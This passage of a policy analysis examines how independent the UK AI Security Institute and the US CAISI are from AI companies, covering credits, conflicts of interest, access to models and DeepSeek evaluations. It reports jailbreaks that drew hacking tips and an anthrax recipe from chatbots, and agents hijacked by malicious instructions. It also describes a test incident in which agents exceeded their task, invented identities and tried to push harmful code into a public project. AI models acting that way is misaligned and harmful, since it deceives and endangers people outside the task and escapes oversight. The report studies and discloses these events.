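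A credit lets the holder use a company's product up to a certain value without paying. The company sets the product's price, so it also decides how much use £100 million in credits will buy. The lab can only spend the credits with the company that gave them, so it can't use them to hire a biologist or buy a freezer.

Credits also cost the giver less than their face value. If serving £1 worth of model use costs a company 40p in chips and electricity, and the lab uses only 60% of its credits, a £100 million gift would cost the company £24 million. These figures are invented, and companies' real costs may be quite different. The gift would cost more if the company were short of computing power and had to turn away paying customers to serve the lab, because it could then lose up to £60 million in sales.

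The gift may still be useful to the lab, which needs to use models heavily and might not have been able to buy the same access with cash. Companies limit the information their public models give about dangerous biology, and "trusted access" generally means relaxing some of those limits for users they have vetted.

The lab will become dependent on its suppliers later, as scientists write software around a particular model, learn how it behaves and check their results against it, which makes switching slow and expensive. The credits will also run out. If the lab used £200 million of them over five years, it would use £40 million of model time a year. Its £100 million of public money over the same period is £20 million a year. To carry on at the same rate and prices, the lab would need twice its annual public budget just to pay its suppliers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity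 lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government gave no time period for its £100 million, so I assumed five years.

The lab has some protection because it can move work between several suppliers. The government has also promised a scientific advisory committee but has not yet announced its members. Stan noted that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date either, so nobody can yet judge how well the lab's safeguards will work.

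The main worry about UK AISI is that the Cabinet Office, which houses the institute, has also arranged for a national laboratory to depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for biology work. A bad result in the institute's tests for biological weapons risk would now embarrass a supplier to the government's own lab. But the lab's managers have no say over the institute's reports, so any pressure would have to come through ministers. People who work on biosecurity also have their own reasons to want to know about a dangerous model.

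The lab will also help the medicines regulator shape rules for AI-designed medicines. The lab's donors may have a commercial interest in those rules, so the advisory committee should probably watch that work closely.

Earlier in October, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years to British academic labs that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Academics are among the few outsiders who could notice if a government tester had become too lenient with companies. If they too come to rely on the industry for computing power, fewer people will be able to check the institute's work without a company's help.

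### Pay, and Ian Hogarth's shares

UK AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star. That is high for the civil service, but many of them turned down or gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty". The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

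People who gave up that much money to join the institute are unlikely to be thinking mainly about their next salary, though they may hope for jobs at the companies later. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, went to the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The pay gap may do more harm by limiting how long such people can afford to stay. If experienced testers keep leaving, the institute will find it harder to argue with a company about a technical result.

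Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had a more direct conflict. He is a technology investor and was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the middle of 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. An early investor's stake would grow less than the company's value, because companies issue new shares as they grow.

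Selling his stake in Anthropic was the right safeguard for Hogarth. It was stronger than a promise to recuse himself from discussions of the company, which the chair of a testing institute could hardly avoid. A sale doesn't end old friendships or change how an investor sees the industry, but it meant that Hogarth gained nothing when Anthropic's value rose, and he gave up a lot of money as a result.

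### Matt Clifford's two jobs

The best-known moves from government to the companies involve politicians and advisers, not testers. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak concerns a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, concerns a paid job in Anthropic's external affairs team. In both cases the committee considered what information and influence the applicant might bring to the company.

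Matt Clifford's case caused more trouble because he planned to hold a public post and a company job at the same time. He had written the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and helped build the taskforce that became UK AISI. In January 2025 the government made him the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. The post was unpaid, and he declared his outside interests and agreed measures to manage them, according to *Matt Clifford*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025). Since 2022, he had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money.

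Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed the conflict of interest and decided in August that he could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. His new job, which became public on 2 September, was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America.

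Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister two days later. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed it, what would protect ARIA's independence and commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone step aside.

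ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, so Clifford was going to work for one of ARIA's suppliers. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives had negotiated the licence without him, using outside lawyers. ARIA and Anthropic also both backed the Alignment Project, though the fund had awarded its first grants months before he changed jobs.

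Clifford decided on 6 September to resign, and said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The next day Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six more questions. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked whether the government would publish its assessment and review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies.

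The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September and defended the original assessment as in line with the code of conduct for public boards (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay under stricter conditions until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time, and Clifford had to keep out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit the company. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts of interest.

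He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal, or offer to publish the August assessment. The new conditions suggest that the first set was too weak. In August, officials accepted an overlap with no end date, but by late September they wanted fortnightly reports and a ban on new partnerships even for an overlap of two months.

Critics still had objections after he resigned. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now compete against the well-connected man who was meant to be their champion. But a government that wants experts from industry has to let them go back,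 or fewer will come. A waiting period and a published assessment would have met much of the criticism without banning the move.

The Next Web found no allegation or evidence that Clifford did anything improper. ARIA does not test models, and nothing in the case suggests that he affected UK AISI's findings. But officials judged a conflict of interest manageable when senior MPs from two committees did not, and it took public attention to change the arrangement.

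### What the institute has found since the gifts

There is no public evidence that a company's gift or job offer has changed any of UK AISI's findings. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to a New York Times article carried by The Star. The Times reporter visited the institute in May 2026, three months after OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. Davies's team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, taking about six hours to get hacking tips from it.

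A captured institute would probably leave out a finding like this, but it is only one case. A fair comparison would be difficult because the leading American developers all have some tie to the British government, which leaves no obvious comparison group without ties. The biosecurity gifts are also too recent to have had a visible effect.

The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. During the same visit, four of its experts got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax. The New York Times agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, so readers don't know whether its maker is one of the donors.

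## United Kingdom: how testers lost and regained access to American models

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and until September 2026 the big American developers almost always did. That month it emerged that Anthropic had launched a model without showing it to the institute first, and that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American agencies test new models before the British. The White House reportedly changed its mind in October.

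### What the companies share, and on what terms

The arrangement gives the institute far more access than a paying customer gets. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI have given its experts tools that the public cannot use and details of how their safeguards work. As a "trusted testing partner", the institute can also switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). With the filters on, testers would struggle to tell whether a model was unable to attack a network or had been blocked from doing so.

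Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the United States had the same access (Sandle).

The government's memoranda and the institute's account of its work with the two companies do not specify what the companies may withhold or who makes the final decision on publication. Separate agreements may cover some of this. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, oversaw agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others for the institute to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

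In November, Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI. Byrne posted a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A government institute may have better publication terms than that evaluator did, but outsiders cannot check.

### What the institute published about named companies

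The institute's best-known report of 2026 is its April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept from the public. The testers first gave it puzzles that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, while no model could solve any a year earlier.

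The institute then gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network to take over, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The institute noted that its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say how the model would perform against a well-protected target.

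Anthropic had little reason to mind findings that backed up its own warnings about the model.

In November the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. The following February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Its May update reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done substantially better than either trend predicted.

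On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the test within about an hour. The institute published a statement about a week later, in August. It had run a cyber exercise 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent had gone beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to argue for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

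The institute attributed 17 of the 19 actions it counted to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two, both from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, as later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The institute also listed its own mistakes. It had left internet access open and had no live monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, its task setup led the agent to believe wrongly that there was no legitimate solution. The institute said it hadn't reconsidered these risks quickly enough as models improved. It planned to have METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

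Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized the lapse in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn was less critical of the experiment and thought the institute was right to disclose what had happened.

### How embarrassing were these reports?

The August statement shows that the institute will publish information that embarrasses both itself and the government that runs it. But it may have had little choice. It needed to warn GitHub, where the agents had been active, and contact other people they had affected, so the story could easily have come out another way. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed their own incidents in the preceding days, which made it less awkward to name them. The institute also stressed that nobody could buy the models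 in the form it had tested, which was a fair point but also helped the companies.

Findings about safeguards are a better test of the institute's independence. In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5. According to Quartz, the company said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request). A customer could easily take this to mean that the models had passed the institute's tests, though the statement came from the company selling them.

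The institute has also allowed unflattering results to become public, including the six-hour break-in to OpenAI's chatbot that the New York Times reported. Outsiders do not know how often it finds something equally bad and tells only the developer.

### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

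Anthropic did not explain its decision. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company and told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to offer the model more widely (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

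On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In June, the same office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier seems inconsistent with that policy, unless American agencies had already finished testing the model.

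A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

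| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | UK AISI's access before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | Tested, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | Tested, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | Withheld |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House request; not confirmed by Anthropic |
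| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House request; not confirmed by OpenAI |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connected the request to the three models launched on 22 September. Neither company had replied to him when he published.

The order of events is also unclear. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House made its request in late September, but the model had been out since 1 September. Either the White House had privately asked for the restriction weeks before Politico heard about it, or Anthropic held the model back without being asked.

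The 17 days are therefore only the gap between two news stories. At least 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. It is not clear whether the institute has received the model since, or whether American agencies still get access first. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could see again, though the September reports mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

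### Was Anthropic punishing its critics?

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute within a month of the institute's statement about Mythos 5. Withholding a model after such a statement could teach a public tester to be more discreet. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted the sequence but added that Anthropic had not linked the two events.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not retaliating against the institute. OpenAI appeared in the same August statement and still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had published nothing comparable about Anthropic's models, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. The White House request is enough to explain the later events.

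Still, the institute's staff worked for weeks without a public explanation from the company. Anyone drafting the next critical report in that period would have had good reason to wonder whether they had lost access to a model because of the last one. That worry can make a tester more cautious even if it is mistaken.

### What good relations were worth

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed memoranda with the British government and backed the Alignment Project, but British testers still lost access to their models when the US government objected. Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the companies did not resist its request.

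This counts against the idea that a country can gain influence over AI companies by being a good host. The companies had reasons to keep Britain happy, but they had stronger reasons to keep the US government happy, since it could restrict their exports and was already deciding who received some of their models. In June, the US government had briefly cut off all foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

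American investment did not give Britain much influence over Washington either. In September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, but by April 2026 talks on the wider technology deal appeared to be frozen. An opinion article in The National (2026) attributed this partly to Trump's objections to Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules. If so, the White House was using the promise of technology investment to seek concessions from Britain on other matters.

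Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". He argued that the American government sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thought that governments should make testing compulsory. However, a British law might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

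McBride may be too pessimistic, because the institute did regain access. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph's report, wrote that this followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. That account is plausible, and it is the main evidence that good relations helped. Washington also stood to lose useful test results by shutting the institute out, since it had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

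But lobbying had failed a few months earlier. When Washington cut off foreign users in June, Downing Street asked for an exemption, and a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The October reversal also came as the administration was becoming less hostile to safety measures in general. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. The White House had only ever asked companies to wait for an American review, so some of the delay would have ended anyway.

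Narayan's lobbying, which was diplomacy between two governments, probably helped, though it is impossible to say how much. Reports of the reversal do not credit the companies, or any agreement they had signed with Britain, with restoring the institute's access.

Britain doesn't seem to have secured the reversal by keeping quiet. When the news broke, Narayan was preparing a speech for the next day saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The companies did not seem to hold the dispute against Britain, and within two weeks both had pledged credits to its new biosecurity laboratory.

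### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's next prominent intervention was its 29 November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed that, on the current course, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

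Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day and published the letter that afternoon. He called the institute "a global asset" and set out four principles for governing AI, including independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside their laboratories.

An institute concerned mainly with reassuring investors would not have written this letter, but writing it did not require the directors to defy anyone powerful. Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency, and the warning gave him a reason to act. He also told the MPs that people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had been telling him that governments needed to intervene. The passages he read out criticised the direction of the whole industry without naming a company.

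## United States: from safety institute to industry's point of contact

Unlike Britain, which has to attract foreign AI companies, the United States is already home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A harsh test report is unlikely to drive any of them abroad. But the American government also wants to keep these companies ahead of their Chinese rivals and help them sell to the rest of the world. A harsh report could hurt both aims, because competitors and foreign regulators could quote it.

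The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American business and decides which advanced chips may leave the country.

### A safety institute inside a measurement agency

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. His administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained the choice in July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. She said she wanted testing, guidance and research to inform one another, and that NIST had long experience of combining them (CSIS transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

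The institute's guidance, including a draft with 21 practices for preventing the misuse of powerful models, was voluntary. A consortium of 280 organisations, including the frontier developers, helped the institute with evaluations and guidance. Kelly's head of safety, Paul Christiano, co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback.

She also made an economic case for the institute, as British ministers did for theirs. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," she said. So the Commerce Department was already treating safety testing as good for business before Donald Trump returned to office.

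In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

### What changed in June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute kept its name until June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary.

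CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The statement also gave it six duties:

- help to write security guidelines and voluntary industry standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
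- look for security holes, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. An opinion article by Carvao (2025) described it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

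The second duty supports MacKenzie, since it keeps the voluntary testing of American models more or less intact. But the duty to resist foreign rules is new and is in tension with that testing. If CAISI found that an American model's safeguards were weak while the European Union was considering stricter testing rules, publishing the finding would give European officials their best argument for those rules. The wording lets CAISI accept a foreign rule that is necessary and not burdensome, but a body with this duty is unlikely to look for one.

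### The export programme

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. On 23 July Trump also signed an order to promote exports of American AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the aim as exporting the country's "full technology stack, from chips to models to standards" to allies and partners. It argues that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

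Selling the whole stack makes commercial sense because a country that has bought American chips and built its services around American models and standards would find it expensive to change supplier. The Commerce Department later authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, saying this would promote "continued American AI dominance".

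CAISI can help this programme by working on the standards that the government wants other countries to adopt, and by publishing evaluations that can give foreign buyers evidence that the main alternative is worse. Neither these activities nor its published duties require it to be lenient with American models. But the government is trying to sell those models abroad, so it has little reason to publicise their faults.

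### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

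- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
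- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and said CAISI's findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion about foreign AI was a sales message that went well beyond the evidence, since CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models and no French or Korean ones.

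NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, was more restrained. It reported that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that the model performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with a level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

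p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

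The size of the gap varies a lot from one benchmark to another, as a selection of the scores shows.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Moving software to another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
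| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 did nearly as well as or better than the American models on the last three benchmarks but fell far behind on the first three. CAISI built two of those three itself, and it keeps the PortBench tasks private, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the work. It has a good reason to keep them private, since developers can't train their models on unpublished questions. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks beforehand instead of picking them by their results. It checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

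The report also contained a finding that does not help promote American AI exports. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found to be close in ability and price. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs, by as much as 53%, and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. This suggests that CAISI's staff report what they find, even when political leaders have chosen the subject.

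### What CAISI has published about American models

Both DeepSeek reports include American models, but mainly for comparison. CAISI has done far more work on American models than it has published. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but it gives no results.

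The public has sometimes learned about the findings from the companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the American and British institutes in September 2025. OpenAI said its work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities in its agent. Its engineers first thought existing protections made these flaws useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Anthropic said government testers had found a universal jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

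These discoveries were valuable, and the companies deserve some credit for disclosing them, but they chose what to disclose and when. CAISI published its own account of DeepSeek's flaws, while the public learned much of what CAISI had found in American products through accounts of how the maker had fixed them.

The institute has published more in the past. In late 2024, under its old name, it released joint reports with UK AISI on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

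### Trade, security or confidentiality?

Confidentiality explains part of the difference. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them without the company's permission. American developers give CAISI models that are still secret, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and they would probably stop if it published everything it saw.

After a model's release, CAISI could test the public version as any customer can and name the company whose safeguards failed most often. The 8% jailbreaking figure in its first DeepSeek report covers the American models as a group, and NIST's summary doesn't show which of them did worst. UK AISI has published critical findings about named American models without permanently losing its access. If CAISI's agreements forbid publishing such findings, the American government accepted worse terms for the public than it needed to.

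Security is a good reason to study Chinese models, particularly when they are spreading quickly. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Businesses need to know if their agents can be tricked into giving away passwords. But security doesn't explain why a security report should compare prices, or why weaknesses in American models, which many more American businesses presumably use, should get less attention.

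Trade aims best explain the price comparisons, the interest in adoption and Lutnick's commentary. CAISI's mandate also includes assessing international competition, so covering these subjects was part of its staff's job. Trade and security both seem to have shaped what CAISI published, while confidentiality accounts for much of its silence about unreleased models. There is no sign that CAISI altered its measurements to suit any of these aims.

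### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The administration was worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and was about to implement a new executive order.

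The pause is hard to reconcile with the theory that CAISI exists mainly to advertise American AI, because the reports it stopped included those on Chinese models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish again. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, he praised CAISI for exposing DeepSeek's security flaws and argued that open research helps American developers compete.

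Congress began asking about the pause in August. CAISI had not resumed publishing by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In the meantime, Scale AI published some of its joint work with CAISI. The company, which builds tests for governments and businesses, has had a research agreement with the institute since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes their first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The typical model answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. Models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

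That result reflects poorly on the industry as a whole, so the partnership hasn't prevented all bad news. But Scale also sells testing services, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could "easily" build similar tests in any other area the government cared about. An institute with little money may find it hard to turn down that offer.

### More agreements, little money and no permanent director

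CAISI has gained access to more companies' models since its conversion. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

CAISI's budget hasn't kept up with its responsibilities. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, describes CAISI as "tiny" and says it has lost staff. If CAISI had spent a full year's budget on the 40 evaluations it had completed, each would have cost $250,000, leaving nothing for standards, research or its work abroad.

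OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI does not want a weak tester, but it does not prove that CAISI is tough. OpenAI may also prefer dealing with familiar technical staff in the Commerce Department to dealing with intelligence agencies or the White House.

Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall, the replacement, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST, the parent agency, has also been acting director since then.

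The White House has moved closer to running CAISI directly. In April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

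Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both may happen, but more influence would not make CAISI's officials more independent.

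A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The House science committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would call the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the centre's mandate by press release, but the centre would still belong to a department that promotes American business.

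### How the White House came to control releases

The White House quickly gained influence over model releases in 2026. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations early access to Mythos. It cited national security and doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new organisations and the government.

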